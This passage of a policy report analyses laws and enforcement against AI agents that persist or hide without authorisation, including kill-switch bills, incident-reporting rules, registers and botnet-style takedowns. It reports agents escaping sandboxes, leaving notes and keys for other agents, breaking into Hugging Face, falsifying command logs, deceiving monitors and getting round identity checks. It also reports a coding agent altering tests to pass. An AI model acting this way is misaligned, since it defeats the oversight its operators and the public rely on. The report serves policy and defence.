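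The item on concealment is the most relevant here. One advantage is that it requires no proof of motive, so it would apply equally to an agent that hides on its own initiative and one that hides on a criminal's instructions. Another is that it requires no damage, so a company could not wait until somebody was hurt before acting. But it covers only concealment from a mechanism, so it would miss the engineer's forgotten agent, which conceals nothing, and might not cover an agent that misleads its supervisor in conversation.

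Without a threshold for harm, DHS could also receive many reports of minor incidents. A coding agent that alters a test so that its faulty program passes is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, which is arguably a loss-of-control scenario. If a company ran a million tasks a day and something like this happened in ten of them, it would have to send DHS about 3,650 reports a year. The few reports about hidden copies could easily get lost among them.

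### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, had at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

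Palisade's figures imply that one H100 chip costs $2.50 to $4 an hour. At those prices, $100 million buys 25 to 40 million hours, enough to run 10,000 chips for roughly 100 to 170 days. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use twice as much before reaching the threshold. As prices fell, the bill would exempt larger and larger models without anyone having decided that they were safe.

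The revenue test is also ambiguous because it refers to revenue from "such technology" in the previous year. If the phrase means a particular model, a model released this year would have no revenue from the previous year, however much its developer earns from older ones. A court would probably read it to mean the whole product line, which avoids the problem, but a drafter could remove the doubt by referring to the company's revenue from all its AI systems.

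CISA could fix much of this, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and then every year. In its decisions, it would have to consider how developers make weights available. This matters for open-weight models because a developer cannot stop a model that other people are running on their own machines. A strict rule would in effect forbid covered companies from publishing the weights of covered systems, while a loose one would exempt the models that an escaped agent could most easily use.

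The same difficulty arises with a closed model that escapes. Its developer would no longer be able to stop every copy, and could owe a penalty for each day this lasted. CISA could consider the developer's degree of fault, but the bill does not specify whether the developer's duty covers copies outside its control.

### Shutdown orders and penalties

If DHS determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to act in proportion to the danger. The company might have to suspend certain accounts or shut down the whole system. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey the order while waiting for an answer. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

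These short deadlines suit a threat that may be copying itself. However, the power to issue an order begins only after an incident. A credible warning that an agent was about to copy itself elsewhere would not be enough, unless its preparations already amounted to concealment or loss of control.

Penalties would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue from the system takes in about $1.4 million a day, less than either penalty. A company with $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, and the higher penalty would be only 36% of that. For the largest companies, the Attorney General's power to ask a court for an injunction may matter more than the fine.

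A company under an order would also have to preserve the system's weights and telemetry (technical records of its operation). To protect this evidence, the government would require one kind of persistence while ending another. OpenAI did something similar without an order after the July incident, announcing on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted its internal research model and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

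Preserved weights are still a working copy of a model that has just caused a serious incident. The bill sets no time limit for keeping them and no standard for storing them. A drafter could add that the weights must be encrypted, that two people must approve each use, and that the company may delete them when the investigation ends.

### The bill and the Hugging Face incident

Lieu and Moran presented the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the problems that led the Commerce Department to use export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill's wording probably doesn't cover either.

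The break-in may not count as a covered incident, because the term only includes events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, which was a structured test, and Broadband Breakfast also pointed out that one of the models had never been offered to customers. Still, the exemption has a sensible purpose, because a company should not have to report to DHS every time a model resists shutdown in a test like Palisade's.

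| Events in 2026 | Why the bill might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| May: agents in training left notes and reached the internet | Training is not obviously testing, and the agents got round restrictions | OpenAI did not offer the model to anyone |
| 8–13 July: agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had made Hugging Face's servers part of a test | The attack began in a structured test |
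| July: some agents falsified records of their commands | The system concealed an action | They aimed at an automated scorer, which may not be a "monitoring mechanism" |

How much of the attack the exemption covers depends on the meaning of "outside". The exemption covers the whole attack if the word refers to where an event began, but it ended when the agents reached other people's computers if the word refers to where the event took place. The definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", which supports the second reading, but the bill doesn't attach that condition to "other structured testing". On the first reading, the bill could require OpenAI to report the notes that agents left in May, because those agents were in training, yet excuse it from reporting the break-in in July.

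It is just as uncertain whether the research model is covered. The condition about offering a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system. OpenAI presumably meets that condition through its public products. Its unreleased models are then arguably covered if they cost enough to develop, and OpenAI has described this one as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the words "such technology" in the definition could be read as limiting the company's duties to the systems it sells.

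A rule should state whose knowledge counts as the company's, because this can change when a report is due. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. If that made the company "aware", a report would have been due around mid-June, almost a month before the break-in. If the company became aware only when its leaders understood what was happening, the reporting period would have started in July.

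The other event fits the bill's wording less closely. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Weak safeguards are not in themselves sabotage, concealment or pursuit of an unintended goal, so DHS would have had no covered incident to base an order on.

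A rule that exempted everything that began in a test would have missed many of the year's best-documented incidents. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened during tests. OpenAI has described two more incidents involving its models, one during evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and one at Irregular, an outside testing company.

CISA might not be able to correct this. Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the July print lets it update only the definitions of companies and systems. Congress could solve the problem by limiting the exemption to events that stay on computers set aside for the test.

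At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it does not pass by then, supporters would have to introduce it again. Its prospects may be better in the new session, because House Democrats will be in control and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

### Other incident rules

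A second American bill is stricter about attempts. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, includes among its covered incidents cases in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" its weights or gain unauthorised access to the systems that hold them. In the Kill Switch Act's example, the system must have succeeded in getting access. The Senate wording is better suited to hidden persistence because a failed attempt may be the only warning before a successful one. The bill also covers deceptive behaviour and unauthorised autonomous action that pose a significant risk and that the military did not already know about. However, it is about AI for the Department of Defense, so it would not cover most commercial agents.

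California already has a law on such incidents, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Larger developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight.

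As enacted, SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hidden agent that had run for a year without killing or injuring anyone would not qualify. Another part of the definition comes closer to covering such an agent, because it includes a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

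California's exemption for testing is also narrower than the one in the Kill Switch Act. It covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption would not cover agents that deceived OpenAI's monitors during that evaluation. The state would still have to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard for the small falsifications that investigators found.

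New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of fifteen days. The shorter deadline makes a large difference for a system that copies itself. At the net growth of 0.1 per copy per day used earlier, the number of copies rises by about 35% in three days and about 350% in fifteen.

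The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names self-exfiltration. Companies that sign the code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's exfiltration of its own weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

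| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reports | Would it cover a hidden agent that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | 15 days | Yes, if the agent hid from a monitoring mechanism outside a test |
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only if it deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Much as in California |
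| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | If it exfiltrated its own weights |

None of these texts would apply to the engineer's forgotten agent. Their drafters wrote them with a few large developers and very serious harm in mind. This keeps the burden on small companies low, but it leaves ordinary operators with no duty to know what they are running.

Congress could also override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in incident reporting and some other areas. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would replace weaker state laws and keep stronger ones, though the revised text had not been published by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast. New York's three-day deadline might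 survive under the outline but not under the original wording.

### What the spyware laws banned

Legislators faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when companies installed programs that people had not asked for and could not remove. California's Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act of 2004 banned particular conduct when combined with deception, rather than all software that runs in the background.

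| Element | California's rule of 2004 |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any person or entity that is not an authorised user of the computer |
| Conduct | Installing software and using it, for example, to reinstall itself after the user has properly removed it |
| Knowledge | Acting wilfully, with actual knowledge, or by deliberately avoiding such knowledge |
| Means | Intentional deception, which includes deliberately giving no notice of an installation |
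| Exempt | Security work, technical support, authorised updates and similar services |

The treatment of knowledge is worth copying. A company that suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it is treated as if it knew. This reduces the advantage of not looking, but it does not cover a company that never thought about the matter.

Texas's 2005 spyware law dealt with hiding more directly. It forbids renaming or moving software, or giving files deceptive names, to stop a computer's owner from finding and removing the software. Neither state required proof that the software had a malicious purpose.

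In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' Windows computers. The software hid its own files, and users had no ordinary way to uninstall it. Some customers who tried to remove it lost the use of their CD drives, and writers of malicious software began using the same concealment to hide their own programs.

Sony BMG's aim of limiting copying of its music was lawful. Texas sued anyway in November 2005, in the first case under the state's new law. The company settled with Texas and California in December 2006 for $750,000 each. In January 2007 it also settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It agreed to disclose such software clearly, obtain consent before installing it, provide a way to remove it, and pay customers up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove it.

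The case supports three choices in a rule on AI. The rule need not exempt software that hides and resists removal just because its purpose is good. Regulators can hold the distributor responsible even if another firm wrote the software, as happened here. The remedy can be mostly notice, consent and a working uninstaller, without a ban on the underlying technology.

Somebody decided to put Sony BMG's software on the CDs, so a court could ask whether that person intended to deceive. But when an agent copies itself on its own initiative, there may be no such person. A claim under California's rule would then fail because nobody had the required knowledge. A rule for AI therefore also needs a duty, independent of intention, to take reasonable care that one's agents do not keep running in secret.

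### A sample clause

The following clause is this report's own illustration, and no legislature has considered it. It turns the earlier five-part test's questions about authorisation, visibility and stopping into duties for particular people.

1. Nobody may set up an AI system to keep running, or to keep the means to restart, unless the owner of each computer it uses has agreed and a named person can find it and stop it.
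2. Anyone who develops or operates an AI system must take reasonable care to prevent, find and end any persistence that does not meet paragraph 1.
3. Anyone who owns or hosts a computer must act on a credible notice that such a system is running on it.
4. A developer or operator who learns of such persistence must stop it as soon as practicable, report it within 72 hours, and preserve the weights, instructions and logs in secure, inactive storage.
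5. Paragraphs 1 and 4 do not apply to a test while the system and its effects stay on computers that their owners have set aside for that test.
6. "Means to restart" includes weights, instructions, notes and credentials, if they would allow the system, or another system continuing its work, to run again.

The morning assistant is lawful under this clause because its owner agreed to it and can switch it off. Archived weights on a developer's own disks are also lawful. How good the wording is depends on how it handles harder cases.

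**The forgotten database agent.** The engineer complied with paragraph 1 when setting up the agent, because the company had agreed and the engineer could stop it. That changed when the engineer left. The company then breaches paragraph 2 if a reasonable employer would have asked departing staff which agents they were running. A small firm with three agents might need only a list, while a bank would need much more.

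Under paragraph 4, a company that cleaned up its systems and found 200 forgotten agents would have to file 200 reports, which would give it a reason not to clean up. A better rule would require a report only when nobody ever authorised the persistence, or when the system had hidden itself or resisted removal. The company would still have to stop the other agents or give them a new supervisor.

The exemption in paragraph 5 would have stopped covering the Hugging Face agents, at the latest, when they reached computers outside OpenAI, even though they were still taking a test. It might have ended earlier, because the agents passed messages through OpenAI's package store, which OpenAI had provided for installing software. Paragraph 6 covers the keys and notes that agents left for other agents, including those running on a different model. A definition limited to running programs or weights would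 not have covered those keys and notes.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, so a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it isn't clear that the report would have prevented anything. OpenAI might reasonably have believed that rebuilding the package store had satisfied paragraph 4, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. To take reasonable care under paragraph 2, OpenAI would have had to ask why the first board had appeared, and the need to ask would be easier for a court to see afterwards than it was for OpenAI's staff at the time.

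**An agent on strangers' television boxes.** Suppose an anonymous person takes an open-weight model, instructs it to spread across household devices, and leaves it to run. That person breaches paragraph 1 on the first day, whatever the agent does later. The owners of the boxes have done nothing wrong until somebody notifies them, and most would then only have to unplug or reset a device.

The reasonable care standard is hard to apply to the model's developer. If publishing weights counts as failing to take reasonable care, the clause in effect bans capable open-weight models, and a legislature should decide that openly instead of leaving it to the interpretation of "reasonable care". If publishing does not count, there may be no one to hold liable, because the only person who broke the rule is unknown. Better wording cannot identify that person. It can require hosts and owners to act when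 notified, but somebody must first discover the agent.

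## How a prohibition could be enforced

To enforce a rule like the sample clause, someone has to record which AI systems have permission to run, find any that run without it, trace each one to a responsible party, stop it, and confirm that no copy remains.

| Step | Who would act | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Operators, and whoever keeps the register | Hidden systems stay off the register |
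| Find | Hosts, payment companies, victims | False alarms outnumber real ones |
| Trace | Investigators and courts | The trail ends at a stolen account |
| Stop | The developer or host, or police if neither can | Nobody controls every copy |
| Confirm | Investigators | An inactive copy produces no activity to detect |

An agent can be stopped before it is traced, as happened when Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents. But an authority that stops an agent without tracing it cannot hold anyone liable or ask anyone where the other copies are.

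### Recording what is authorised

China's Opinions of May 2026 tell officials to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", in the translation by Geopolitechs. A platform would give each agent a digital identity and publish a declaration of what the agent can do. People could look up an agent to see who developed it, how it runs, how it connects to other software and which compliance certificates it holds.

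This is a tentative measure against hidden persistence, because an instruction to explore something puts no duty on anyone who runs an agent. The passage is also in the chapter on technical foundations, beside plans for an "intelligent internet", rather than in the chapter on security. Its main purpose seems to be helping agents find and trust each other.

The Opinions come closer to imposing a duty in sensitive sectors and key industries. There, regulators would decide where people may use agents, and could require filings, tests and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules, so the morning assistant would probably face little more. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 typical uses in the document, from scientific research to social governance, so a full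 register could become very large.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system that is stricter about responsibility. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a register would tie every AI system to one or more identified people or organisations. Each entry would include legal rules that software can check while the agent is acting, and revoking an agent's authority would serve as a "legal kill switch". Blycha and colleagues say that existing identity technology can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

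AULA's definition of an AI agent includes one that another agent has created, "including a copy of itself". This implies that each copy needs its own link to a responsible person, so somebody would have to register it when it is made. A clerk who took five minutes over each entry would have needed 100 hours to register the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board. The software that starts a copy would therefore have to register it automatically. An agent that can start copies without using that software would avoid registration.

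A register is a good way to expose careless operators. If a named person had to renew each entry every year, somebody would have noticed the engineer's forgotten database agent within a year of the engineer's departure, when nobody renewed its entry. A register would not expose an agent that is hiding, or a criminal who runs one, because neither would register.

Registration could still hinder hidden agents if other organisations refused to deal with unregistered ones, as Blycha and colleagues recommend. A hidden agent might get round this by posing as a human customer. Blycha and colleagues also believe that most organisations already have agents in use that they never approved, so many agents would at first be unregistered without anyone intending to hide them.

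### Customer checks and payment records

Every agent has to run somewhere, so hosts are well placed to notice one that should not be there. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. An agent trying to rent a server by itself would struggle to pass an identity check that required a passport or company papers.

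In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, such checks slowed the model but did not stop it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), recounts that Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software repository. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, then found a free email provider with looser checks and registered.

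A check at registration also can't detect problems that arise later. The company with the forgotten database agent is a genuine customer that pays its bills, so it would pass. Its host would have to ask from time to time whether anyone still needs each server, and the company might answer yes without checking.

Payment records have a similar weakness. The cheapest chip in Palisade's tests costs about $720 a month, and a bank would see only a modest, regular payment to a cloud company. The company that pays the bill can learn more by comparing the bill with its inventory and asking about any server that nobody claims. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet may have no bank, although whoever first bought the currency may have had to show identification to an exchange. Payment records are therefore more useful for tracing a known agent than for finding an unknown one.

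### Warning indicators

Intelligence agencies decide in advance which signs would suggest a coming attack, and then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology applies this method to loss of control and proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal that the system's operators did not choose
- manipulation of people
- deception
- action to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
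- acquisition of resources without authorisation
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

A host could observe an AI acquiring resources without authorisation, for example when a server starts using somebody else's account. It could hardly recognise scheming or deception, because that requires examining the agent's reasoning or comparing its reports with its actions. The developer of a closed model can do this, but perhaps nobody will for an open-weight model on a rented server.

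In August 2026 IST rated that summer's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2 on its scale of 0 to 5. It found that in all of them some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These three conditions may be more useful to an inspector than the seven indicators, because an inspector can look for them before anything goes wrong.

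The levels would need sharper definitions before a law could depend on them, because a company facing a shutdown order would dispute how its case was classified. IST found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together in one case at the UK's AI Security Institute. Having three indicators in a single case is one of four features that IST lists for level 4, and measurable harm is another. The case belonged at level 4 if one feature is enough, but level 2 is easier to defend if an incident needs all four, since the testers reported no evidence of harm.

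The intended victims detected two of these incidents. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences, and in the UK case a person maintaining an open-source project spotted and rejected the malicious code. IST points out that other organisations may have weaker defences than Hugging Face.

### Ten rogue agents among ten million

Suppose a country has 10 million AI agents, ten of them rogue. Hosts scan every agent with a detector that catches 99% of rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, the scan would catch 9.9 rogue agents and raise about 10,000 false alarms (9,999,990 × 0.001), so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

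Lowering the rate of false alarms would help far more than detecting a larger share of the rogue agents. A detector that caught all ten would find only 0.1 more on average, and it would raise just as many false alarms.

| Lawful agents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | About half |

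If an analyst needs half an hour for each alarm, checking 10,000 takes 5,000 hours. A small team could do that once a year. But if hosts scanned every day and each day's scans raised 10,000 new alarms, checking them would take 625 analysts working eight hours a day.

A register can help here even though rogue agents are not on it, because hosts can skip the registered agents when they scan. If operators had registered 90% of the lawful agents, the scan would cover only about a million agents and raise 1,000 false alarms. Suppose a second check of the flagged agents catches 90% of the rogue ones and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. Investigators would be left with about ten false alarms and nine real cases, which they could easily handle.

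This calculation is optimistic in two respects. An agent with a stolen registration would escape the scan. The calculation also depends on the two checks making different mistakes, but both might well flag a bank's discreet fraud-hunting agent. The 99% figure is the weakest assumption, because nobody has a large collection of real hidden agents on which to measure it. A detector tested on agents that researchers have caught could do much worse on those still hidden.

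### The cost to everyone else

A host already knows who rents a server and how much computing the server uses. Looking at where the server sends data would reveal more, and reading the agent's files and messages would reveal the most. But those files may contain patients' records or a lawyer's correspondence, and nearly all the people whose files the host reads would have done nothing wrong.

If hosts suspended every flagged agent for a day, and each suspension cost the agent's owner $500, one scan would also cost lawful users about $5 million. A host could instead write to the agent's registered contact and suspend the agent only if nobody answers within 24 hours. In that time, if each copy of a replicator made new copies at a rate of 0.3 a day, the number of copies would grow by about 35%. This delay seems acceptable for a single quiet agent, but not for one that is visibly spreading.

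Identity checks also burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as journalists in dangerous places, and leave companies holding passport scans that criminals could steal. A law could exempt customers who spend less than, say, $100 a month. This would spare hobbyists, but it would also exempt an agent made of text files, which needs only a small, ordinary server. The checks would then mainly catch agents that run their own copy of the model weights.

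A government register would show officials which agents each citizen runs. It could reveal less if it published only a number for each agent and a court had to approve any request for the name of the person running it, though this would slow investigators somewhat.

### Tracing an agent to somebody

An investigator who has found a suspicious agent usually starts with a network address, asks the host which account was using it, and asks a payment company who funds that account. Three companies in three countries may hold these records. If the agent used stolen credentials, the records identify the wrong person, who may not know about the theft.

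Third parties can also hold evidence. IST reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and that the agents had kept track of their work through public text-sharing and file-drop services. If those services had deleted the files, part of the record would have been missing. A duty to preserve data on request would therefore have to extend beyond AI companies.

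Tracing also affects how governments respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government is unlikely to respond to an accident at a company as it would to an attack by another state.

Existing law offers ways to hold a company accountable once investigators have identified it as responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. California could bring the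 case because it knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Tracing is likely to be hardest on the open internet. Reid and colleagues point out that the internet has no central authority and that some of its risks are not the responsibility of anyone who can currently act on them.

### Stopping a system inside one company

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training tested the company's new precautions when it used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. It went on for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, until employees shut it down manually.

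In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI described a stricter system. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the measures. The company trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the host computer, and a barrier around the whole cluster. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and stops the job.

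The halt itself goes through a central system called Control Room. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop.
2. The job asks for more output from the model, as it has to do constantly.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It refuses the request, and the job can go no further.

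OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default, so disabling the switch would not keep an agent running. The halt also does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function into a program.

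The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September the company noticed quickly, but the run would have ended more than two hours earlier if a halt had been ordered when the staff member acknowledged the alert. In June, OpenAI's responders identified an agent run as the source of a security alert and let it continue, a decision that a faster switch would not have changed.

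Control Room also stops only the model's output. It does not remove a password the agent has copied, a note it has left or an ordinary program it has already started. The keys that OpenAI's agents left behind in July would have remained after a halt. OpenAI's staff would still have to search for these afterwards.

The system covers research on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Between research and release, employees use new models outside the isolated environment, and the models can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. At this stage it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on monitoring, which covers all use of its most advanced models. But an internal rogue deployment would also have access to the most resources at this stage.

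So far the main evidence for these measures comes from OpenAI. A regulator could check them cheaply by ordering halts at random times and measuring how long each halt takes. Stan reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

### Botnets as a precedent

A company's kill switch works only on computers the company controls, and orders under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limit. Experts also doubt that one switch is enough to shut down even a lawful service, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. Police work against botnets is the closest precedent for stopping a copy on a stranger's computer.

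In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. German police then used Emotet's update channel to send infected machines a program that removed it on 25 April. In August 2023 the FBI identified more than 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot and redirected the botnet's traffic to FBI servers, which sent the computers an uninstaller.

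The police needed legal authority as well as technical skill, because they were changing software on people's computers without the owners' consent. Since December 2016, American judges have been able to issue a single warrant covering damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. A similar power against AI agents would save a lot of time, but it would also let officials run programs on innocent people's machines. A court should at least ask whether officials have tested the uninstaller and what else it might delete.

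Both operations depended on a central point that the police could capture. Copies of an AI agent may also depend on one, such as a shared message board, wallet or model supplier. But an agent that carries its own weights and instructions can keep working without contacting a central server.

People rebuilt the botnets Emotet and Qakbot, which were active again by November 2021 and December 2023 respectively. Arresting those people could have prevented this, but arresting the person who launched an independent agent would leave the agent running.

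### RAND's options of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures the United States could take against an AI that had spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe. Each measure could have global reach, and a single country might carry it out at short notice.

| Option | What it is meant to do | Why it might fail | Main cost |
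|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics | Buildings shield the computers inside them | Ruined power grids, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Internet shutdown | Stop copies from spreading and working together | Traffic can take many other routes | Disruption of finance, public safety and much else |
| Specialised AI tools | Take computing away from the rogue AI, or delete it | Nobody has built and tested them for this purpose | The tools might themselves get out of control |

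The first option would need about 150 weapons to cover even a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, since Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for an attack on them. Many data centres might also survive while the surrounding power network did not, because a metal-sided building without windows would cut the strength of the pulse inside to a tenth.

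An internet shutdown seems more practical in theory, but a capable AI could work around the loss of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run this system's root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records had expired. Computers could still reach each other by numerical address, however, and the AI could do the same.

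Physically cutting connections would be slower. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, together with key groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most internet traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to organise the search for its copies, and their deletion, without the internet.

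The AI tools resemble Welchia, a worm meant to repair computers. They could be much more selective than the other options, but the people who released one would face the same five steps of enforcement if it went wrong.

These measures would all be disproportionate against a forgotten agent, or even a few hundred copies of a hostile one. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be enough in many smaller cases. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans before a crisis. This is a reason to focus enforcement of a rule on hidden persistence on the stages when there are few copies.

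### Confirming that no copy remains

Investigators can estimate how many copies of an AI they have missed by comparing two searches. Suppose hosting companies find 60 copies by scanning servers, network companies find 50 by examining traffic, and 30 appear on both lists. The hosting companies found 30 of the 50 copies on the network companies' list, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all copies, there are about 100 in total (60 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 80 different copies, so about 20 are still missing.

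Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that a copy missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. Well-hidden copies could easily be missing from both, which would make the estimate too low.

Another test is to wait for new activity. Suppose an inactive copy has a one-in-thirty chance of starting work on any given day. The chance that it stays quiet for 90 days is (29/30)⁹⁰, or about 5%, so three quiet months would be fairly good evidence that no such copy exists. But they would do almost nothing to rule out a few pages of notes in free storage that nothing is scheduled to open.

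Complete removal may be unrealistic even when defenders have the advantage. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm, six years after defenders had cut it off from its makers, who had since abandoned it. Those infections did limited harm because nobody could send them new instructions. A leftover copy of a self-replicating agent would not need instructions, so the standard for removal has to be much stricter. An authority might close a case only after a set period without activity, cancel every credential the agent had used, and keep a description of the agent so that hosts could recognise it if it returned.

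### Open weights, household devices and foreign hosts

Open-weight models make every enforcement step after the record less effective. Many people lawfully download and run the same files, so finding a model on a server does not prove a violation, and deleting one copy leaves the others available. Even when no developer can stop a model, authorities can still act against the hardware it runs on. Two H100 chips in a data centre, for example, have an owner, an electricity supply and usually a bill.

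A prohibition would be harder to enforce on household devices. Anthropic's experiments suggest that slow replication on cheap devices may become possible, and the owner of an infected television box may never have heard of the host, the developer or the prohibition. Manufacturers are easier to reach. Since April 2024, British law has prohibited makers of consumer devices from using easily guessed default passwords. This removes one easy way to break into devices sold under the law, but not older ones already in people's homes.

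Cleaning those devices remotely is uncertain too. In early 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious software from hundreds of home and small-office routers, many of which no longer received updates from their makers. Restarting a router would undo the FBI's protection against reinfection unless the owner took further steps. The lasting remedy was to replace the router, and someone would have to pay for the new one.

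Even when the technical work is easy, there is a legal gap if the host is abroad, because it may ignore a request or take several months to answer. A strict rule at home could also push lawful customers towards foreign hosts, along with the agents the rule was meant to catch. Governments can put some pressure on these hosts by restricting payments. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to ransomware criminals. Sanctions make it harder for a host to receive money, but its servers can keep running.

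### What a country can do without a treaty

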